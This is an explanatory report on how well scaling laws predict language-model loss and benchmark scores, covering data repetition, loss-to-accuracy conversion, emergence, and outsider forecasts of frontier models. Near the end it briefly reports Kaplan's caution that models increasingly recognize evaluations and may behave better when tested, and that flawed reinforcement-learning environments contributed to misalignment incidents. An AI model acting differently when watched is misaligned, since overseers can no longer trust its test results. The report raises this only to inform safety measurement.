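Training instability, in which the loss suddenly jumps or never settles, can only make the largest run's loss worse than forecast. Small runs may give some warning. The transformer design that normalizes after each main block is prone to instability. Lourie and colleagues found that many random configurations of this design ended in a second cluster of poor losses that persisted at 134 million parameters. In the design that normalizes before each block, the losses concentrated near the best value as models grew. A persistent cluster of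 failures is a reason to expect trouble at larger scale, though it can't be used to predict how much a particular failure will raise the loss.

### A different mix of text

A change in the training data can move the loss above or below the forecast. If the new mix is closer to the held-out text, the loss will be lower than forecast. If the developer replaces ordinary web pages with mathematics but still measures loss on web pages, the loss may be higher, even though the model is better at the tasks the developer cares about.

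A change in data quality can also be hard to tell from other changes. The AI developer DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for the best model size on the OpenWebText2 dataset, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

### Repeated text

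Small runs can usually train on new text throughout, while the largest may have to repeat it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with U unique tokens must start repeating them when training compute exceeds 6 × (U/20) × U, or 0.3U² FLOP. With 10 trillion unique tokens, that threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ordinary Chinchilla formula treats repeated tokens as new ones, which makes its forecast too optimistic beyond this point.

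A 2026 law by Lovelace and colleagues adds a term for overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't help it predict other text. As *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* sets it out, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

where R is the number of passes through the text. The third term treats every repeated token as new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with more passes or a larger model and shrinks with more unique text. In single-pass runs R is 1 and the penalty is zero, so such runs contain no information about P, δ, γ or κ. No number of them can show how much repetition will cost.

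The penalty bends the curve because a larger model reduces one part of the loss and increases another. For a fixed amount of text and more than one pass, setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best model size:

α·(A/N^α) = κ·(overfitting penalty)

On 100 million unique tokens, the fitted law predicted that loss would be lowest between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and would rise with more compute. Earlier studies had missed this rise because they used compute budgets at which loss was still falling.

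Some of the bend came from poor tuning. The earlier recipe kept weight decay and other settings fixed, but *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling* found that the best weight decay grows as N^0.398·R^0.660, where N is model size and R is the number of passes over a given text. A model ten times larger, trained for four times as many passes, needs about six times as much weight decay. The old recipe's lowest loss was 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adjusting the settings and averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered it to 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 at ten times as much. A forecast from the old law would have been too pessimistic for a developer who made these changes.

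Large models may also need more careful tuning when text is scarce. The same study found that the best settings became more sensitive as models grew or the amount of unique text shrank. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning became easier as models grew, but in their experiments the amount of text grew too.

The right form for the penalty is still unsettled. Bryant and Liu use c·N^γ/D^δ, where D is the number of unique tokens, so their penalty doesn't depend on the number of passes. They record the lowest loss during training instead of the final one, which assumes the developer will stop before overfitting. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. One of the two exceptions was predicting the highest-compute runs on a set of children's stories, the only language data in their own experiments. An older formula, in which repeated text loses value but never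 does harm, had an error of about 8% there, and Chinchilla's had about 17%.

A developer who expects to repeat text in the target run can repeat it in the small runs too, by cutting their unique text in proportion. The fit is then based on runs that give some evidence of how much repetition hurts performance.

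## Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Marin's loss forecast for Delphi was accurate to within 0.2%, but a developer can't tell from loss alone how many exam questions a model will get right. Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, so it changes slowly and smoothly. A benchmark score depends on a few hundred or a few thousand answers, each marked right or wrong.

### From compute to loss to score

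Most score forecasts take two steps. The developer predicts a loss from model size and training data, then converts that loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers. They show the model the question and measure this loss per byte of the answer instead of per token. They fit the Chinchilla formula to this task loss, L, and convert it with an S-shaped curve:

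accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The effect of a loss error depends on where the model is on this curve. If s is the fraction of the way from guessing to the ceiling, a small loss error ΔL changes the predicted accuracy by about

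a·k·s·(1 − s)·ΔL

The product s·(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5 and close to zero at both ends of the curve. The table shows a four-option test with a ceiling of 100% and invented constants L₀ = 0.9 and k = 10. In every row, the forecast loss is 0.03 too low.

| True task loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.5% | 25.7% | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 33.9% | 36.6% | 2.6 |
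| 0.9 | 62.5% | 68.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 91.1% | 93.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.1 |

The largest model's score is not always the hardest to predict. If smaller models already score 99%, the next one almost certainly will too. Prediction is difficult when all the fitted runs scored near chance and the target run lands on the steep part of the curve.

In that case the curve itself is also uncertain. When L is well above L₀, the formula is approximately

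accuracy − b ≈ a·e^(kL₀)·e^(−kL)

Scores near chance can therefore determine k and the product a·e^(kL₀), but not the ceiling a and the midpoint L₀ separately. Suppose the ceiling in the example were 62.5% instead of 100%, and the midpoint 0.97 instead of 0.90. The new curve would stay within 0.2 points of the old one at every loss above 1.2, but at a loss of 0.7 the score would be 60% instead of 91%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error at these low scores is about 1.4 points, so a forecaster could not tell the curves apart using the small runs. Small runs leave the loss floor uncertain for much the same reason.

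Bhagia and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to every fit. This prevents large errors in the curve when the small models can barely do a task, but it makes the curve's maximum accuracy largely an assumption.

### Probability on the wrong options

A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it prefers the correct answer to the other options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a significant reason such scores are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.010 and the most likely wrong answer 0.008, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.024, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower.

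The evaluator scores a multiple-choice question by converting each option's loss into a probability, dividing it by the total for all the options, and awarding a point if the correct option has the largest share. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and found that these steps progressively weaken the statistical relationship between the result and scale.

The last conversion discards a lot of information. With four options, the model is always right if the correct option's share is above one half and always wrong if it is below one quarter. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. For example, a correct option with a share of 0.40 wins if the three wrong options have 0.20 each, but loses if one of them has 0.45.

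If these effects varied at random from question to question, a long test would average most of them out. They matter more when many questions have the same sort of tempting wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied how the probabilities of correct and incorrect options change together as compute grows, and suggest that researchers may be able to fit scaling laws to the incorrect options too. A forecast could then include the probabilities of both correct and incorrect options.

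### Scores that stay flat, fall or turn around

Researchers call an ability emergent if the score stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply. Inverse scaling means the score falls as models grow, and U-shaped scaling means it falls and later recovers. All three can make a forecast from small runs wrong, because the trend in those runs is flat or in the wrong direction.

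Some emergence comes from the scoring rule. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) repeats a simple example from earlier work by Schaeffer. A model has to produce an answer of ℓ tokens without a mistake. If it gets each token right with probability p, its score is p^ℓ. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.34 nats per token but raises the score by less than 3 points. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers the loss by slightly less, 0.31 nats per token, but raises the score from 3% to 60%. A developer who tracked the token probabilities would see steady progress.

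The scoring rule does not explain every sharp rise in benchmark scores. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Instead of accuracy, they used the average of −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the probability the model gives to all the options, because this measure registers small changes. The overall MMLU score still rose sharply beyond a threshold.

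As models scaled up, they got worse on the hardest questions before improving. On the easiest questions, they improved, got worse, and then improved again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until about the compute at which models began improving on the easiest questions for the second time. Wu and Lo found opposing trends in five other datasets with emergent scores, including one on arithmetic.

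One of the hard MMLU questions, about the direction in which heat "doesn't flow", suggests why a model might get worse. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation. A model that has learned the physics but overlooks the word "doesn't" will do worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a possible explanation in deep double descent, a pattern in which error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

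Sorting questions by difficulty may exaggerate how far the easy and hard groups move apart. Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same below-threshold models whose trends they plotted. Very small models spread their probability fairly evenly across the answers, and larger ones guess more confidently. Sorting puts questions with lucky guesses in the easy group and those with unlucky guesses in the hard group, so the groups would move apart even if the models had learned nothing. This doesn't obviously explain why both groups later improve together.

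Wu and Lo also tried to predict the sharp rise in accuracy using models below the threshold. They fitted one polynomial to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. They report that this captured the rise well on three datasets. But they chose each threshold by hand after seeing where accuracy rose, which a developer can't do before training the larger models. Polynomials can also be badly wrong outside the range of the data they were fitted to. The results suggest that a flat average can hide useful trends, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can predict when a sharp rise will come.

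### Forecasts of individual benchmarks

Bhagia and colleagues tested their two-step method on two large target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They fitted the method to 16 smaller "ladder" models, which came in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. Training the whole ladder took 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. By the usual formula for training compute, the smaller target took about 80 times as much as the largest ladder run, and the larger target about 200 times as much.

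The table gives the predicted score minus the actual one, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Social IQa | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −10.4 | −11.1 |

The errors on the top four benchmarks are within about 2 points, and those on the other four average 6.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues found that the scores or losses on the harder benchmarks often fluctuate more between neighbouring checkpoints. But on each of the eight benchmarks, the errors for the two targets have the same sign. Random fluctuation in the targets alone would rarely produce this pattern. The errors more likely come from the ladder of small models that both forecasts share, either because the fitted curves had the wrong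 shape or because noise in the small models affected both forecasts.

Predicting task loss and converting it to accuracy both produced errors. The loss formula fitted the ladder models to within 1.2% on every benchmark, but its error averaged 5.2% on the 7B target and 6.6% on the 13B target. When Bhagia and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the targets' true task loss, its accuracy predictions were still off by about 3.6% on average. On the two ARC benchmarks, both steps made the predicted score too low. On Social IQa, the predicted loss was too high, but the curve converted loss into too high a score, so the errors partly cancelled and made the method look more accurate than it was.

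The same questions can also be predictable in one test format and emergent in another. Bhagia and colleagues compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer. In another common format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. They chose the full-text format because models can't do the letter version until they have several billion parameters, more than any model in the ladder.

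Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss step. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, their direct law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The law has two constants, compared with nine in the two-step method, and still produces an S-shaped curve. It assumes that enough compute would bring every score to 100%, which mislabelled questions can prevent.

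The Apple researchers dropped runs near chance, which makes statistical sense because a few such runs could tilt the whole curve. When Q is small, a small error in Q produces a large error in −ln Q. If Q is 0.02 but the measurement is uncertain by 0.01, −ln Q could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6. At Q = 0.5, the same uncertainty gives a range of only 0.67 to 0.71.

The error on larger models averaged 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). When Krajewski and colleagues moved the cutoff between fitted and predicted runs, the error stayed fairly low on most benchmarks. But reliable forecasts required fitted runs above a minimum compute that differed by task, so a developer who hasn't reached that minimum can't count on the 2-point average.

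When the same researchers compared their direct law with two versions of the two-step method, the direct law's average error was 1.5 points and the two-step errors were 4.4 and 4.7, even though the two-step curves often fitted the small runs better. Bhagia and colleagues had found that two steps worked better than one for MMLU and HellaSwag. The Apple targets used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run, compared with about 200 times for Bhagia's 13B model, so the direct law's advantage may not hold for longer extrapolations.

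OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts also included a direct fit. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

Marin used two steps to forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, Delphi models score near chance on these tests, although the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The runs used to fit Delphi's scaling law are all below that level, so they provide little data on how probability turns into accuracy. Marin therefore fitted the S-shaped curve for that step to models from outside the suite. The model card gives no forecast error for the three benchmarks, so Delphi's success in predicting loss does not yet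 show that its score forecasts are accurate.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 language-model runs with up to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. The network predicts the scores in the rest of a new run from the scores in its first 20% and the model's probabilities on held-out text. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy.

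Hu and colleagues used the true loss as the input to those curves at every predicted point, so the entire 3.56 error comes from converting loss into score. The error was around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. This is a concern for anyone who uses a curve fitted to other developers' models, although Marin's loss on the benchmark's answers should transfer better than the general loss that Hu and colleagues used.

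Much of the network's advantage comes from using the run's own early scores. On HellaSwag, the S-shaped curve had an error of 4.0 points, the full network 0.5, and a version that used only past scores 0.9. A developer has no such scores before a large run begins, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

### Why some studies are so much more pessimistic

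Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report the most pessimistic figure in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28 were flat, noisy or falling, or they changed direction or jumped suddenly.

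Gadre and colleagues had drawn a much more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. They predicted the average error rate (the share of wrong answers) of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks, using one-twentieth of the compute needed to train each model. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for the model trained on RedPajama, a public collection of text, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for models trained on two other datasets.

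The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if a model with about 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on it. That left 17 of the 46 tasks, almost the same share that Lourie and colleagues count as predictable. The two selections are not identical, though, because Gadre's 17 tasks include CommonsenseQA, and Lourie and colleagues found that its score changes direction with scale.

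Averaging over tasks explains more of the accuracy of the average-score forecasts. Forecasts for the same three models on single tasks were often far off. The error on HellaSwag was 26% for the RedPajama model and about 80% for the other two. If single-task errors were independent and typically around 15%, the average over 17 tasks would be off by about 4%. By that standard, an error of 2.94% is ordinary and one of 0.05% was partly luck, unless the scaling law fits averages better than single tasks. An average is also of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a model will be able to do a particular task.

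Dropping near-chance runs and tasks is fair because a developer can apply the same rules before training the target model. Gadre and colleagues chose their tasks using only small models, and Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because scores in the ladder didn't rise steadily. But the published error then covers only abilities that small models already show. It does not show how well the method predicts an ability that is still at chance in every fitted run.

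The 39% figure is not the chance that a forecast will work for a larger model or a different benchmark. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line, so they counted a sudden jump as a failure even though an S-shaped curve might fit it once there were runs on both sides. Some trends were also hidden only because the runs covered too narrow a range of loss. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in another group's models but did in Gadre's, which covered a wider range.

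Small changes in the test can also alter the result. Of ten tasks that both groups used, Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the groups. CommonsenseQA, for instance, scaled cleanly in the other group's models. One difference between the set-ups was that Gadre's version had fewer answer choices.

How predictable a task seems depends on what the developer wants to know. *DataDecide* (2025) tested whether small models can show which training data will produce the better large model. This took little compute for ARC but was difficult at every scale for Social IQa. In the ladder forecasts, however, ARC had the largest errors and Social IQa some of the smallest. If Social IQa scores differ little between models, a forecast can easily come within 2 points and still fail to identify the better model. For choosing training data, eight scaling-law methods did no better for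 their compute than ranking small models of a single size.

The studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles imply. A developer can often predict a score within a few points if the small runs already score above chance, the target model doesn't use too much more compute than those runs, and the test and the training data stay the same. Even then, predicting a score requires larger fitted runs than predicting loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model to within 0.7% without using their 1.4-billion-parameter model. When they left that model out of the score fit as well, the error in the predicted 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. By the usual formula for training compute, leaving it out increases the extrapolation factor from about 24 to about 280.

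### What equal loss says about ability

Models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities even if they reached it differently. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which a smaller model trained on more text and a larger one trained on less performed about equally well when their pretraining loss was the same. Gadre and colleagues limit their version of this claim to average scores and to models trained on the same data.

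A developer can estimate one model's abilities from another model with the same loss. But the target run should reach a lower loss than any model in its series, so the series contains nothing to compare it with. A developer may know that the loss will be 2.25 without having tested a model at that loss. Another developer's model may have reached a similar loss, but it was probably trained on different data.

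The relationship between loss and benchmark score can change with the training data and the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models scored much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

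A model can also become far better at a skill such as arithmetic without any visible effect on the loss curve, because the curve shows an average over all tokens. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the overall loss falls by 0.001. At an overall loss of 2.25, that is about 0.04%, much less than Delphi's forecast error.

Hu and colleagues found direct evidence that averaging token probabilities discards useful information. They gave one version of their network the average probability on held-out text, and gave the full version the probability of each token. The full version was more accurate on all ten main benchmarks, though the difference on MMLU was tiny. On eight of the ten, the version given the average did worse than one given only past scores.

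## What this means for forecasts of frontier models

The accurate forecasts described so far came from people who controlled the training runs. Many forecasts of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, come from outsiders such as policy researchers, safety evaluators and rival developers, who work from published scores, release dates and estimates of compute.

### What outsiders do not know

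A developer can train a series of models that differ only in scale. But one company's successive products also differ in architecture and data, and the company rarely explains how. In recent years they have also differed in the amount of reinforcement learning. A loss forecast covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the developer gives the model problems and rewards successful answers.

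A new model in a product series may use no more compute than the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes each GPT release before 2025 as roughly 100 times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5. An outsider who extended the pattern would have put the wrong compute into the scaling law and got a wrong forecast even if the law were perfect.

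Estimates of compute for finished models are uncertain too. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. He put most of the 2026 releases below 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far below, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor does little harm because it changes only the amplitude, but overestimating only the newest model's compute flattens the fitted curve. In the four-run example, with an exponent of 0.15 and a known floor, tripling the assumed compute of the top run lowers the fitted exponent to 0.13 and makes the next forecast of excess loss 16% too high.

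### Forecasting from many developers' models

Outsiders can make up for some of this by pooling models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude in compute. Using the two-step method, Epoch AI took each model's loss from an existing scaling law and converted it to scaled compute, the compute that would give the same loss with an optimal split between parameters and tokens. The researchers then fitted the S-shaped curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the benchmark scores of the stronger ones.

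Epoch's forecasts of overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, had an average error of 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in scaled compute, and the error grew gradually with distance. The Apple researchers' controlled runs had an average error of 2.0 points on individual benchmarks over a slightly shorter distance, so the mixture of models probably made Epoch's forecasts somewhat less accurate. Errors varied much more on single tasks. The method predicted more than half of these tasks with an error below 10%, but it was far off on others, especially multiple-choice tasks.

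The researchers held out models by scaled compute, not by date, which made these back-tests easier than real forecasts because a fit could include small models that did not yet exist when a larger one came out. The method also needs parameter and token counts, which developers of frontier models now often keep secret. Epoch forecast that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. Those two figures differ by a factor of eight, even though the forecast is for an average over many tasks.

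Observational scaling laws don't require every developer to turn compute into capability equally well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced them in 2024, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the benchmark scores of many public models and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. These combinations are the coordinates of a shared capability space. Along a coordinate S, each model family f follows its own line:

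S = θ_f·ln C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a model family uses compute. An S-shaped curve, the same for all families, then converts the coordinates into a score on a harder task. One developer may need five times as much compute as another to reach a given S, but two models with the same S should score about the same on that task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This helps an evaluator estimate the result of an expensive test on an existing model. Before the model exists, the forecaster has to extend the family's line, but a developer who changes the recipe with every release in effect starts a new family each time.

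A third approach ignores the typical model and estimates the best scores that developers have reached at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) plots the scores of finished models against the pretraining compute of the base models behind them, and fits a curve near the upper edge. For a chosen quantile τ, the fit minimizes a smoothed version of the pinball loss. If y is a measured score and ŷ is the curve's value at the same compute, this is

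τ·(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − τ)·(ŷ − y) otherwise

With τ = 0.95, a model above the curve adds 19 times as much to the fitting loss as one equally far below it, so the curve rises until only about 5% of models lie above it. The fit favors high scores because they show what the compute allows, whereas a low score may only mean that someone tuned the model badly.

The upper edge fitted to earlier generations of models held up fairly well on later releases for most tasks, but in mathematical reasoning the edge kept rising. According to the study, the true edge may also lie above the estimate if the data include too few models from a better recipe. The study describes the estimate as conservative, which is right for a buyer who needs to be sure of reaching a certain score, but an estimate that is too low is unsafe for someone worried about a dangerous ability.

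### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders got much better data on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. (These figures are not comparable with the losses near 2 in earlier examples, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.)

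Pachocki links each level to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That model began producing one groundbreaking result after another, which Pachocki says felt surreal to colleagues who had worked in the field.

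Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki had the data that outsiders lack, including the recipes, compute figures and losses. If he could not predict which abilities would appear at which loss, better data alone will not let outsiders do so.

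The link between loss and ability is also less certain than a list of milestones makes it seem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time. With so few models, it is hard to separate the effect of loss from those of better reinforcement learning and tools.

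Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the loss floor for this code. He expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. The compute needed to reach the next window also depends heavily on the floor. With an exponent of 0.15 and a fixed recipe, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 8 times as much compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 850 times as much if it is 0.65.

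Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not exceed a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't settle who would verify the milestone.

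### Doubts about the measurement

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens contained 10% more text on average, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 0.99 with no change in ability. That is slightly more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change in this direction would hide real progress after GPT-4. Dividing by the amount of text removes the problem:

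bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested using this measure to compare developers. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same code sample and already used the same tokenizer, so it could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Suleyman called this a special case. Other developers would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

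The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI has admitted the held-out sample is small. The curve measures how well models predict code, which Pachocki says is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the text OpenAI trained them on.

### Kaplan's reply

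Jared Kaplan, who recommended such large models based on his 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit.

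Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
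|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss still has some use in forecasting, despite the results in the table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both trained without the heavy reinforcement learning used for o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Two models are very little evidence, but they fit the view that loss describes the base model and that reinforcement learning then adds a gain that has to be forecast separately. For o3, that gain was more than twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

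Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could easily get around a limit on loss by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. If the limit were set per token, for example, they could use a tokenizer with longer tokens.

He also warns that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In its automated tests, models with larger pretraining runs had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize evaluations, so part of that improvement may be because they behave better when they know they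 are being tested.

Pachocki had already listed the omission of reinforcement learning as a weakness of the metric, so he and Kaplan disagree more about what to limit than about the facts. Kaplan would also track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures assess the danger more directly, but most are available only late in development. A developer can monitor loss during pretraining and stop before crossing a limit, whereas a test of the finished model can only show that the model has already crossed one. Loss is therefore worth keeping as an early warning, even if Kaplan is right that it makes a poor limit by itself.

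### Trends in calendar time

Without reliable figures for compute, forecasters often plot capability against release date and extend the line. That line is a trend in calendar time, not a compute scaling law. If a developer's compute grows by a factor g each year and the recipe stays the same, the excess loss is multiplied by g^(−a) each year. With g = 4 and a = 0.15, it falls by 19% a year. If the developer stopped increasing its compute, the trend would end even though the scaling law still held. Better algorithms could also speed up the trend without a change in compute.

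OpenAI's loss figures form a trend of this kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to them for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68–0.70 would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

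The factor of seven depends partly on where the series begins. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A series that began with GPT-4 would have an almost flat first line and a ratio much larger than seven. A forecaster who extended that flat stretch in late 2025 would have missed the 2026 acceleration, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

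METR's best-known trend concerns time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives a doubling time.

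In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the doubling time depends heavily on the first year in the fit. As a simple illustration, the last column below extends METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) forward one year at each rate.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
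| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

After two years, the highest and lowest forecasts would differ by a factor of 22. A fit that starts later is more relevant if progress did speed up, but it includes fewer models, so each of the newest ones has more leverage.

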